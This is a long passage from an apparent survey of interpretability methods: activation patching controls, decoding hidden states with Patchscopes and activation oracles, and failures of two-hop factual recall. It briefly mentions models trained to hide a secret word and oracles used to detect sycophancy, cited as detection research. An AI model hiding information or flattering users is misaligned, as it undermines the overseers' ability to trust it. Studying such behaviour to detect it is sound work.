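With the riddle, the right state had no detectable advantage over a random vector. The prompt still contained the problem and the model could solve it, so diverting the model from its first step was apparently enough to restore the answer. With the wrong examples, the right state recovered 18 percentage points more than a random vector, so its content mattered, but the random vector still recovered about three quarters as much as the right state.

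Tai also tried using the same donor state for every riddle problem. In Qwen, this recovered the correct answer in 55 percent of about 30 problems, compared with 61 percent when each problem had its own donor state and 16 percent when the state was replaced with zeros. A single state that works for so many problems can't contain the answer to each of them.

### Other controls

The most basic control is a self-patch, which copies the failing run's own state back into the same place. The output should not change. If it does, the software has a bug, such as patching the wrong position. A self-patch cannot show that a real patch transfers anything meaningful.

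Patching in random vectors tests whether the effect comes from general disturbance, but only if they have the same norm, or length, as the vectors they replace. A much longer vector would dominate the residual stream, and a much shorter one might have little effect. Researchers can also patch random components. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares the chosen attention heads with the same number of heads from outside the supposed circuit, to check whether patching any group of heads at those positions would work just as well.

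Shuffled donors are real states from other prompts, so they differ less from what the network normally processes. The same paper also uses donors that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. If the patch still works, it must carry something that does not depend on the specific tokens. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) further separates rule from answer by using some donors that share only the recipient's rule and others that share only its answer. If a donor with the same answer but a different rule works as well as the usual donor, the patch probably carries the answer.

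Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes a patch that raised the log-probability of the expected answer by shifting the context in some general way, without transferring the operation. The patch used an attention head in Qwen2.5 7B that seemed to be important for adding and subtracting clock times. Copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from a differently worded subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

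Some recipients should not change when patched. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studies questions whose right answer depends on an unstated constraint, and its donor prompts state that constraint. The patch must shift the recipient towards the right answer by more than 1 nat (1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). It must also shift a second version of the question, with the constraint removed, by no more than 1 nat. A patch that pushed every prompt towards the donor's answer would fail this test.

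A similar check varies the donor. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) patches one attention route in a transformer whose prompts vary in three quantities. The patch changed the answer only when the donor differed in a particular one of the three. This is better evidence of what the route carries than a single successful patch.

### One success among thousands of attempts

A sweep over many layers and positions offers many chances to succeed by accident. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied states from step-by-step solutions into runs that had to answer directly. They tried every token of the written solution at about half of the layers. For a solution of 150 tokens and 16 layers, that is 2,400 patches per question. If each has a probability $p$ of giving the right answer by accident, and the attempts are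 independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 500 and $n$ at 2,400, the chance of at least one success is 99.2 percent. Real patches are not independent, since states at neighbouring layers and positions are similar. But even 100 independent attempts with a 5 percent chance each would produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time. So recovery "by at least one patch", which Mehrafarin and colleagues report for 99.5 percent of questions in one model, is weak evidence on its own.

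The success rate of individual patches is more informative than whether at least one patch works. It averaged between 18 and 35 percent, depending on the layer and model. When the states behind successful patches were replaced with random vectors of the same norm, 20.7 percent of those patches still gave the right answer, which shows that the content of the states usually mattered. But at that rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99 percent of the time, so a single success is weak evidence. Random vectors may do worse at other places, and their successes may be concentrated in easy questions, so a fair comparison would repeat the whole search with random vectors.

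Choosing the layer that scores highest in a sweep creates a milder version of the same problem. Its score is partly due to chance, so it tends to fall on new questions. In Tai's riddle setting with Qwen, the best layer recovered 60 percent of the 30 problems used to choose it. The same layer recovered 47 percent of 100 problems in a rerun and 40 percent in the audit.

Tai also split the problems in half at random 5,000 times and checked whether both halves had the same best layer. In the three settings in the table, they did 49, 33 and 0 percent of the time. Broader bands of layers chosen on one half recovered 18, 33 and 45 percentage points more than the remaining layers on the other half. These data support a claim about a range of layers, but not about a single layer.

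### Which component failed?

Restoring an answer shows that the copied state was sufficient in that run, but not that the component that produced it had failed. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In an AND circuit, C needs both inputs to be correct, while in an OR circuit one is enough. The table assumes that all three components are wrong in the failing run.

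| Copied component | AND: repairs the failing run? | AND: breaks the successful run? | OR: repairs the failing run? | OR: breaks the successful run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patching C restores the answer in every case, even though the failure may not have started at C. The weights are the same in both runs, so C behaves differently only because its input is different. If A failed to retrieve a fact, C's output is wrong as a result, and patching C corrects it, as with the neuron in the Nobel Prize example. To show that the answer was lost at C, a researcher has to show separately that C's inputs in the failing run still contained the information it needed.

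Negative results are ambiguous too. In the AND circuit, patching A alone does nothing, although A's failure is part of the cause. Detecting that failure requires patching A and B together, and the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form about 720,000 pairs to search.

### Patches along a learned direction

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and most have little to do with the answer, so researchers often look for a single direction that carries the relevant information and copy only the part of the state along it. One method, distributed alignment search, learns this direction by training it so that copying along it changes the output in the desired way.

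Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the network does not normally use the direction. In their simplest example, a network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number never affects the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

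Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Now patch along the diagonal between the first two numbers, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the states is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its part along this diagonal is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding that to the recipient's state gives

$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network gives the donor's output although the third number, which normally determines it, is still 1. The patch has used a difference in the first number, which has no effect, to switch on the second, which never normally varies. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

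They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using the kind of sentence about John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda used, where the model should answer "Mary". They took patches from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model prefer "John". Patching along a learned direction in one feed-forward layer removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for "Mary", whereas replacing all of the layer's activations increased it by 8 percent. When they left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the patch removed only 13.5 percent.

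Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test, leaving out the ineffective part, to the small network's third number, which both sides agree determines the output. Its direction also has a part that can't affect the output, because it changes the second and third numbers in ways that cancel out. Without this part, the patched network outputs 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation as well.

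Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the geometry of networks, not illusions. They add that patches in GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half the preference still matters, because three such components together could change the answer.

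The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but it is harder to dismiss the comparison with the whole layer, in which patching part of a state has a large effect while patching the whole has none, or even the opposite one. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the small network, patching the third number changes the output by +4, as does patching the diagonal. Patching the other diagonal, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes it by −4. The three changes add up to +4, the effect of copying the whole state.

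Training a direction to maximise its effect favours parts that leave out this opposing contribution. On film reviews, such a direction in the final state of Qwen2.5 0.5B changed the output three times as much as switching to the donor's entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input.

Patching a whole state is less prone to this problem because it involves no training that could select for a large effect. It also copies the opposing parts together, which keeps them from activating a pathway that the donor's own state would have left inactive.

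### States that never occur naturally

A whole-state patch inserts a vector that the model did produce, but in a different prompt, so an English state placed among Italian ones can create a combination that no prompt would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a case of this in Pythia 410M, where copying the layer 14 states at a film review's adjective and verb had 120 percent of the effect of switching to the donor review altogether. The mixed run was therefore more extreme than either natural run. This happened in only one of seven models, so it may be uncommon, but it means a restoration score above 1 does not show an especially complete recovery.

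Adding noise takes a model further from normal conditions than replacing words does, as Zhang and Nanda suspected. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had Gemma 2 2B judge which of two statements was illogical. When they replaced words to reverse the correct answer, the model switched its preference. Adding noise instead made it give both answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task.

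Random vectors and zeros are limited as controls for the same reason. They may fail to restore the answer because they disrupt the computation, even where a state from almost any ordinary prompt would have restored it. A fairer control is a donor prompt with an unrelated question that the model answers correctly. Researchers can also measure the damage from mixing prompts by patching between two prompts that the model already answers correctly with the same answer. If the model then starts making mistakes, a failed patch elsewhere may be due to the mismatch and not to missing information.

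## How can a transplanted state be decoded into words?

The controls in a patching experiment test particular guesses about what a copied state carries, such as an answer or an instruction. A more open-ended approach is to use a language model to put the state into words. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copied states into a separate prompt worded to elicit their contents. For example, they took the state at "States" from a sentence mentioning the United States and put it in place of the "x" in "The largest city in x". If the model continues with "New York City", the state held enough information for the model to produce that answer.

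### How a Patchscope works

A Patchscope has two groups of settings. The source settings pick out the state to read: a prompt $S$, a token position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. The target settings determine how to read it: a decoding prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in that prompt, a function $f$, a model $M^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$. The method has four steps:

1. Run $M$ on $S$ and save the hidden state $h_i^\ell$.
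2. Apply $f$ to this state. If $M$ and $M^*$ are the same model, $f$ usually leaves the state unchanged. If they differ, $f$ is a learned translation from one model's format into the other's.
3. Run $M^*$ on $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Replace the state at position $i^*$ with $f(h_i^\ell)$, then let $M^*$ finish and write a continuation.

The source can be a successful run or a failing one. Since $T$ normally contains none of $S$'s text, information about $S$ can reach $M^*$ only through the copied vector.

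Several older methods are special cases. In ordinary activation patching, $T$ is the failing prompt and the state goes into the layer it came from. In the logit lens, $f$ leaves the state unchanged and $\ell^*$ is the last layer, so the model unembeds the patched state directly. The wording of $T$ doesn't matter, because the patch overwrites everything that earlier layers computed at that position. The tuned lens is the same except that $f$ is learned.

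Patching at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers turn the state into words. The model can then write whole sentences, and it can use states in formats that the output step cannot. But the remaining layers may also add information that was not in the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the model can get the information from the state with the help of those layers.

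### Three decoding prompts

The simplest decoding prompt gets the model to repeat a token. It contains examples such as "cat→cat; seven→seven", followed by a final token whose state the patch replaces. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this prompt to predict a model's next token from its intermediate states. They tested four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on 2,000 text samples. From layer 10 onwards, this method matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, with gains of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. No method worked well in the first ten layers, where the model is still combining the words of the prompt.

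A second kind of prompt states a relation and leaves a gap for the subject, as in "The largest city in x". In tests on 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it did significantly better than a linear probe on six and worse on one. The table shows average accuracy across source layers for five of the 12.

| Fact to extract | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5% | 48% |
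| Country a food comes from | 5% | 64% |
| Country's currency | 18% | 51% |
| Star's constellation | 18% | 18% |
| Category of an object | 66% | 55% |

The comparison gives the Patchscope an advantage over the probe. The probe could choose only among answers in its training data, and companies rarely share a CEO. The probe also had only one guess, while the Patchscope was run at every target layer and counted as correct if any continuation contained the answer in its first 20 tokens.

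The third prompt elicits a description by listing a few examples, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ending with "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the state at "x" with the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the state from layer 1 or 2, Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself. The model apparently combines the words of a name gradually, starting with those nearest the end.

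Across 400 well-known and obscure names, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then less so. The decline is likely because the patch replaces "x" only from layer $\ell^*$ onwards, so the model can still use the original "x" from earlier layers when it generates the description. For Paris Hilton, the layer 5 state produced "Socialite and television personality", but the layer 10 state produced "x is a placeholder". Decoding may therefore fail at later layers because of the method, even if the state still contains the information.

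### Combining decoding with repair

Researchers can narrow down where an answer was lost by combining decoding, which suggests what the failing run already had, with a repair test, which shows which donor states help it. They first decode the failing run's states layer by layer to find the last layer from which the model can still produce the right answer. They then patch in the donor's state at that layer and at later ones.

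A model with 32 layers might answer "The Smiths" when asked in one wording which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and "Oasis" when asked in another. The table lists some invented results and what they would suggest.

| Where decoding the failing run gives "Oasis" | Which donor state restores "Oasis" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The state at "Boardwalk", layer 14 | The model never retrieved the fact |
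| At "Boardwalk", only from layer 24 | The state at "Boardwalk", layer 14 | The model retrieved it too late |
| At "Boardwalk" from layer 14, never at the last token | The last-token state at layer 20, but no state at "Boardwalk" | The model did not carry it to the end |
| At the last token, layers 14 to 20 | The last-token state at layer 24, but not at layer 20 | Later layers displaced it |
| At the last token, layer 14 to the end | Only the last-token state at the final layer | The output step failed, or the model withheld the answer |

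In the fourth row, layer 20 is the last layer that decodes correctly. Transplanting the donor's state from that layer does not help, probably because the failing run's later layers override it too.

If the layer 20 patch does restore the answer, the donor's state must differ from the failing run's state in some way that affects the answer, although both decode to "Oasis". The donor's state might represent "Oasis" more strongly, or lack a signal that favours "The Smiths". Or the failing run's state may never have contained "Oasis", and the decoding prompt supplied it.

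### When the decoder supplies the answer

The state at "Boardwalk" almost certainly identifies the venue. When it is patched in at x in a prompt such as "The band that played its first gig at x", the model could look up Oasis during decoding, even if it never did so in the failing run. A failure to retrieve the fact would then look like a failure to carry it to the end of the prompt.

A simple control is to type "the Boardwalk" in place of "x" and patch nothing. If the model completes this prompt with "Oasis", a correct decoding does not show that the state contained the band. The CEO and currency tests in *Patchscopes* could not have passed this control, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that the model could already produce when given the relation and the subject's name in plain text. A state that held only the name could have been enough to decode every item correctly.

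In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined whether decoding a model's internal states into words reveals privileged information, meaning information that someone can get from those states but not from the model's inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). LIT trains the decoding model to answer questions about states and gives it the states of all tokens at one layer. As a baseline, they gave the same decoding model the original text and the question, but no states.

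On six kinds of facts from earlier tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 percent with text alone, 64 percent with LIT and 38 percent with Patchscopes. Ministral 8B averaged 68, 61 and 27 percent. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15 states. When Llama answered from these reconstructions, it again averaged 64 percent. High scores on these tests therefore show that the states preserve the input text, but not that the decoder found anything else in them.

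Li and colleagues then designed a test in which the text was not enough. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people and left the decoder untrained on them. The target read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder had to supply facts such as the person's favourite food. There were three versions:

- In the first, the facts fitted the names, so a decoder could guess a country from a surname. LIT got 72 percent of countries right.
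- In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. LIT named the country that the target had learned in 3 percent of cases, and the country that fitted the name in 94 percent.
- In the third, people, countries and foods all had made-up names. Both methods scored zero on every kind of fact, although the target itself could recall 50 to 92 percent of them, depending on the kind.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on two kinds of shuffled facts, scoring 24 percent on favourite sports and 27 percent on board games, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each target layer. When Li and colleagues gave a model 32 attempts with text alone, it scored 19 percent on both.

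They also reversed the test by training the decoder on made-up facts that the target had never seen. When the decoder was then used to read the target's states, it got between 12 and 50 percent of these facts right. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

The wording of the decoding prompt matters too. In one example, a LIT decoder received the target model's states from text about a New Zealand coin, along with a question that included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, and its answer agreed with that claim. The Patchscopes average also rose from 38 to 49 percent when the same evaluation was run in sequence instead of in parallel.

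The zero in the third version is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder had never seen answers such as "Braiseroast" and might have been unable to name them even if the states contained them. The target also may not retrieve a person's favourite food when it reads only the name. The other results are harder to explain in these ways, especially the 94 percent of countries that fitted the name but contradicted what the target had learned.

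### Tests that text alone cannot pass

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) responded to the 2025 version with decoders trained on about a million examples of several kinds. The researchers recreated the test with shuffled facts, using 100 invented people. Training the decoders raised accuracy on open models from about 5 percent to about 14 percent, and a decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The researchers note that even linear probes had reached only 25 percent on a related dataset, so the states may contain little of this information.

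They also used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used internal states. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on these models, so it must have got at least some information from the states. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made such answers more reliable by sampling ten and accepting a word only if it appeared in at least eight. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of cases with an answer.

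Another test keeps the text fixed and changes the state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different word. The decoder gave a different answer for each version, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text alone.

Less artificial differences are harder to detect. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected 54 phrases that a model had written both for complete problems and for problems with a missing measurement. The model's state should have differed between the two, even though the words were the same. The oracle gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified what was missing. When they asked the oracle for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model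 wrote it, the oracle kept replying "10" or "12", even when the answer was −8369. It did better when they added a "pirate" direction to the model's states, detecting the change before it was visible in the text.

These failures matter for lost answers because the difference between two runs is usually more like a missing measurement than a secret that training has reinforced thousands of times. Studies of lost answers also cannot easily use a decoder that lacks the fact, because the decoder is normally the same model, which by definition can produce the answer in some other prompt. A model from a different family might not know the answer, but it would struggle to read the states. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LIT scored 41 to 84 percent when Llama decoded its own states, and 0 to 20 percent when Ministral decoded them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this kind of advantage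 to the format that a model shares with itself, without assuming any special self-knowledge.

A more practical test is to decode three states at "Boardwalk" with the same prompt and a target layer chosen in advance. The states come from the successful run, the failing run, and an unrelated sentence that mentions the venue. If all three decode to "Oasis", the decoder is probably looking up the band from the venue's name. If only the successful run's state does, it contains something the other two lack, and patching it into the failing run can test whether that restores the correct answer.

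A failure to decode "Oasis" would not prove that the state lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle can fail to name a concept that is present in a state, even when other methods can read it. In yes-or-no questions, the cause can be a misplaced cut-off like the one Villuri and colleagues found. In tests by Bauer and colleagues, one oracle was biased towards "No", so its answers detected sycophancy no better than chance, but its logits ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83 percent of the time.

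### Checking a description against the state

Newer decoders include a check that does not require knowing the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a state and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation between states. A description can still contain false claims, because it may get a name or number wrong and yet allow most of the state to be reconstructed. The researchers found that invented details usually fitted the general theme, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

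In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that a description must predict the whole range of states it could apply to, not just a single state. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct the input text and another to answer questions from the reconstruction. This makes it easier to tell whether information was missing from the reconstruction or lost while answering, but the reconstruction is little help in finding an answer that the input text never contained.

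Editing a description also makes a new kind of patch possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into states, and added the difference between these states to the model's own state. About half of the time, the model changed its ending to match, for example to "a ferocious mouse". This shows that adding the difference can affect what the model writes, but a strong push towards "mouse" might have worked even if the original description had been wrong.

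## At which stage does factual recall break down?

To continue "The official religion in Thailand is" with "Buddhism", a model has to combine a subject (Thailand) with a relation (official religion). The usual account of how it does this goes back to research by Mor Geva and colleagues in 2023. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, illustrate it with this example:

1. In the early layers, the state at the last token of "Thailand" gains information about the country.
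2. The relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Around the middle of the network, the logit lens often ranks "religion" first there.
3. Attention heads in later layers extract the fact that matches the relation, and "Buddhism" replaces "religion" at the top.

The first step fits the causal tracing results of Meng and colleagues, who found strong effects in middle layers at the end of the subject's name. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order for the other two steps in Llama 2 7B by comparing last-token states between questions in different languages. States for different relations, such as a capital and an official language, began to diverge around layer 9. States for the same relation but different countries stayed alike until about layer 12. This suggests that the model works out the relation before the answer.

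Two kinds of question add steps to this sequence, and models often get them wrong despite having stored the facts. For a two-hop question, the model must find an intermediate answer before the final one. For a question in a language other than English, it must give the answer in that language, even if it first retrieved the answer in a form closer to English.

### The missing link in a two-hop question

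To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity. His name isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out internally.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". From the rest, they selected the 202 to 595 cases per model in which the model answered both single questions correctly but got the combined one wrong.

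To find the bridge, they used a Patchscope that describes the entity represented in a hidden state. At the last token of "Imagine", it produced the bridge entity for 41 to 78 percent of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The bridge first appeared early, on average between layers 5 and 12 in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt, on average between layers 13 and 18.

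This order suggests one way recall could fail. Each layer has its own weights, so if "John Lennon" only emerges at layer 15, a fact about his marriage stored in layer 10 comes too early to be used. Recall would then depend on the remaining layers, which may not contain the fact.

If this is what happens, the bridge should appear later in failures than in successes, or information should leave the word "Imagine" before the bridge appears. The table shows the average layer at which each event first occurred.

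| Model | Bridge appears, successes | Bridge appears, failures | Information moves on, successes | Information moves on, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

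Llama 3 8B fits the explanation well. In its failures, the bridge appeared three layers later than in its successes, after information had already moved on. But the bridge appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers.

The other comparison looks more consistent, since in five models information moved on earlier in failures than in successes. But the criteria for successes and failures differed. One of the tests blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token across seven layers at a time. In successes, a block counted only if it made the answer wrong, while in failures it counted if it changed the text at all. The looser criterion for failures would tend to give earlier layers even if the timing were the same.

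### Giving the model more layers

Back-patching tests the explanation by intervention. Biran and colleagues ran a failed question, saved the state at one position and layer, then ran the question again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The method needs no successful prompt because the donor state comes from the failed question itself. If "John Lennon" emerges at layer 15 and that state is patched into layer 8, layers 9 to 15 have another chance to supply Lennon's spouse.

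Back-patching repaired 32 to 66 percent of failures at the last token of "Imagine" and 36 to 62 percent at the last token of the prompt, depending on the model. A question counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some repairs may be accidental, as in the search by Mehrafarin and colleagues.

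The same counting rule explains why questions that the models already answered correctly stayed at 100 percent. A question counted as correct if at least one pair of layers left the answer intact, no matter how many other pairs broke it.

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) used a fixed pair of layers, always copying activations from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. They trained a classifier to choose the positions, although it chose nearly all of them. On 1,024 two-hop questions from a different dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 23.6 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for step-by-step reasoning. Patching therefore fixed a net 6 percent or so of the model's failures. The comparison with Biran and colleagues is rough, because these failures include questions for which the model lacked one of the facts. Still, back-patching seems to have a real effect, though a much smaller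 one than the search over all pairs suggests.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had also used Patchscopes to repair wrong answers to two-hop questions, patching a state from the first part of the question into a prompt for the second part. In this example, the state for "the performer of Imagine" would replace the "x" in "The spouse of x is". As Jan and colleagues point out, someone has to split the question by hand. A successful repair shows that the model can find the second fact once it receives the result of the first, but not why the original run failed, since the new prompt also removes everything else that might have interfered.

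### A late first hop or weak recall?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models work through such questions one hop at a time. If models did, the bridge should appear before the final answer. The researchers tested this with the same kind of Patchscope. Among questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which both the first bridge and the final answer could be decoded, the final answer appeared first in 37 percent of those with two hops, 46 percent of those with three and 70 percent of those with four.

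The averages support this less clearly. The final answer came before the first bridge in only one of the six combinations of model and number of hops, four-hop questions in Llama 3, where it led by 1.4 layers. Two filters for noisy decodings reduced this lead to 0.2 and 0.8 layers. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes tend to produce common entities such as countries when they read early layers, and these can match an answer by accident. For two-hop questions, the kind that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge came first on average in both models.

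Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions in the prompt, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. The last token may then receive some information about "Yoko Ono" directly from the wording, before the model has identified "John Lennon". Some failures would occur because this early recall is too weak, and others because later attention selects the wrong fact. In support of this, the final answers were harder to decode in failed questions than in successful ones. Back-patching would work because a state from a later layer strengthens the recall of the answer in earlier layers, which could happen even if the first hop was not late.

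They also tested whether early recall at the end of the prompt affects the answer, by copying states from a run with added noise into a successful run. In GPT-J, damaging early layers at the last few tokens hurt the answer more than damaging the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damaging those tokens mattered much less than damaging the subject. So GPT-J was the model that relied on early recall at the end of the prompt, even though only Llama 3 had an inversion in its averages.

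Back-patching should sometimes work under either explanation, so its success rate is not enough to choose between them. Knowing what the copied state encodes would help. By the time the model reaches "Imagine", it has read "the spouse of the performer of", so the state there could encode John Lennon, Yoko Ono or something that merely improves recall.

A different question could serve as the donor, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Jolene is". Dolly Parton performed "Jolene", was born in Tennessee and married Carl Dean. A researcher could take a later-layer state at "Jolene" and put it into an earlier layer at "Imagine":

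- "Carl Dean" would mean that the state carried the bridge, and the model then looked up the spouse.
- "Tennessee" would mean that it carried the donor's finished answer.
- "Yoko Ono" would mean that it improved recall in some general way, or disrupted whatever had favoured the wrong answer.

Biran and colleagues' explanation predicts "Carl Dean". It also predicts that if the pair of layers is fixed in advance, back-patching will mostly repair questions whose bridge appeared late. If it repaired questions with an early bridge just as often, that would favour the weak-recall explanation.

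### A model that uses its layers more than once

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (October 2026), Mu and Wang did a similar swap on the language model Ouro. Ouro passes the text through the same stack of layers four times and can give an answer after each loop. Because the layers repeat, any fact in its weights is available again in the next loop, which removes the limitation Biran and colleagues described.

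Each prompt contained all the facts needed to answer its question. It described four people, four boxes and four colors, and asked something like "What color is in Bob's box?", where Bob's box is the bridge. After the first loop, the two sizes of Ouro answered at least 95 percent of single-fact questions correctly, but 58 and 65 percent of two-hop questions. After the third loop, they answered 94 and over 99 percent of the two-hop questions correctly.

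Mu and Wang then copied attention queries from the third loop into the first. An attention head's query determines which earlier positions it reads from. They replaced the queries at the last token in every layer and head, a choice they had fixed before the first run. The table shows how many questions this repaired, out of those the model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. Guessing among the four colors would repair 25 percent.

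| Queries copied from loop 3 | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 90% | 97% |
| Different question | 24% | 21% |

This is much stronger evidence than a search over layer pairs, because there was only one place to patch and queries from other questions did no better than guessing. But for the smaller model, a repair means only that the right color ranked highest among the four. That model did not write any color after the first loop, with or without the patch.

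In the swap, the donor and recipient prompts asked about the same person but gave that person different boxes. If the queries carried the bridge, which is the box, the model should name the color that the recipient's prompt gives for the donor's box. The smaller model did so in 45 percent of cases and the larger one in 48 percent, while they gave the donor's answer in only 13 and 8 percent, respectively. The queries therefore seem to carry an intermediate result more often than a finished answer. But in the larger model, another 35 percent of answers followed the position of a line in the prompt, so the queries may partly encode a position instead of a particular box.

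The result may not apply to ordinary models that recall facts from their weights. On natural questions with the relevant passages in the prompt, the larger model's queries repaired 34 percent of failures, compared with 19 percent for queries from other questions. The smaller model showed no clear benefit, and a swap in the larger one did not show that the queries carried the bridge. Mu and Wang also moved queries from later to earlier layers in two models without loops, which hardly helped. However, they moved them by at most 16 layers, while the third loop of the smaller Ouro is 48 layers after the first.

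### Facts learned in fine-tuning

A model can also fail to combine facts that it has just learned. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, or trained them further, on facts from a biomedical database. For example, a model might learn that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then be asked which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled about 99 percent of them individually, but answered only 8 to 18 percent of these two-hop questions correctly.

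The researchers used self-patching, which extends back-patching to both directions. They copied the state at the first entity (here, "embryo") from any layer to any other layer within the same question. Accuracy rose to between 32 and 54 percent when a question counted as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

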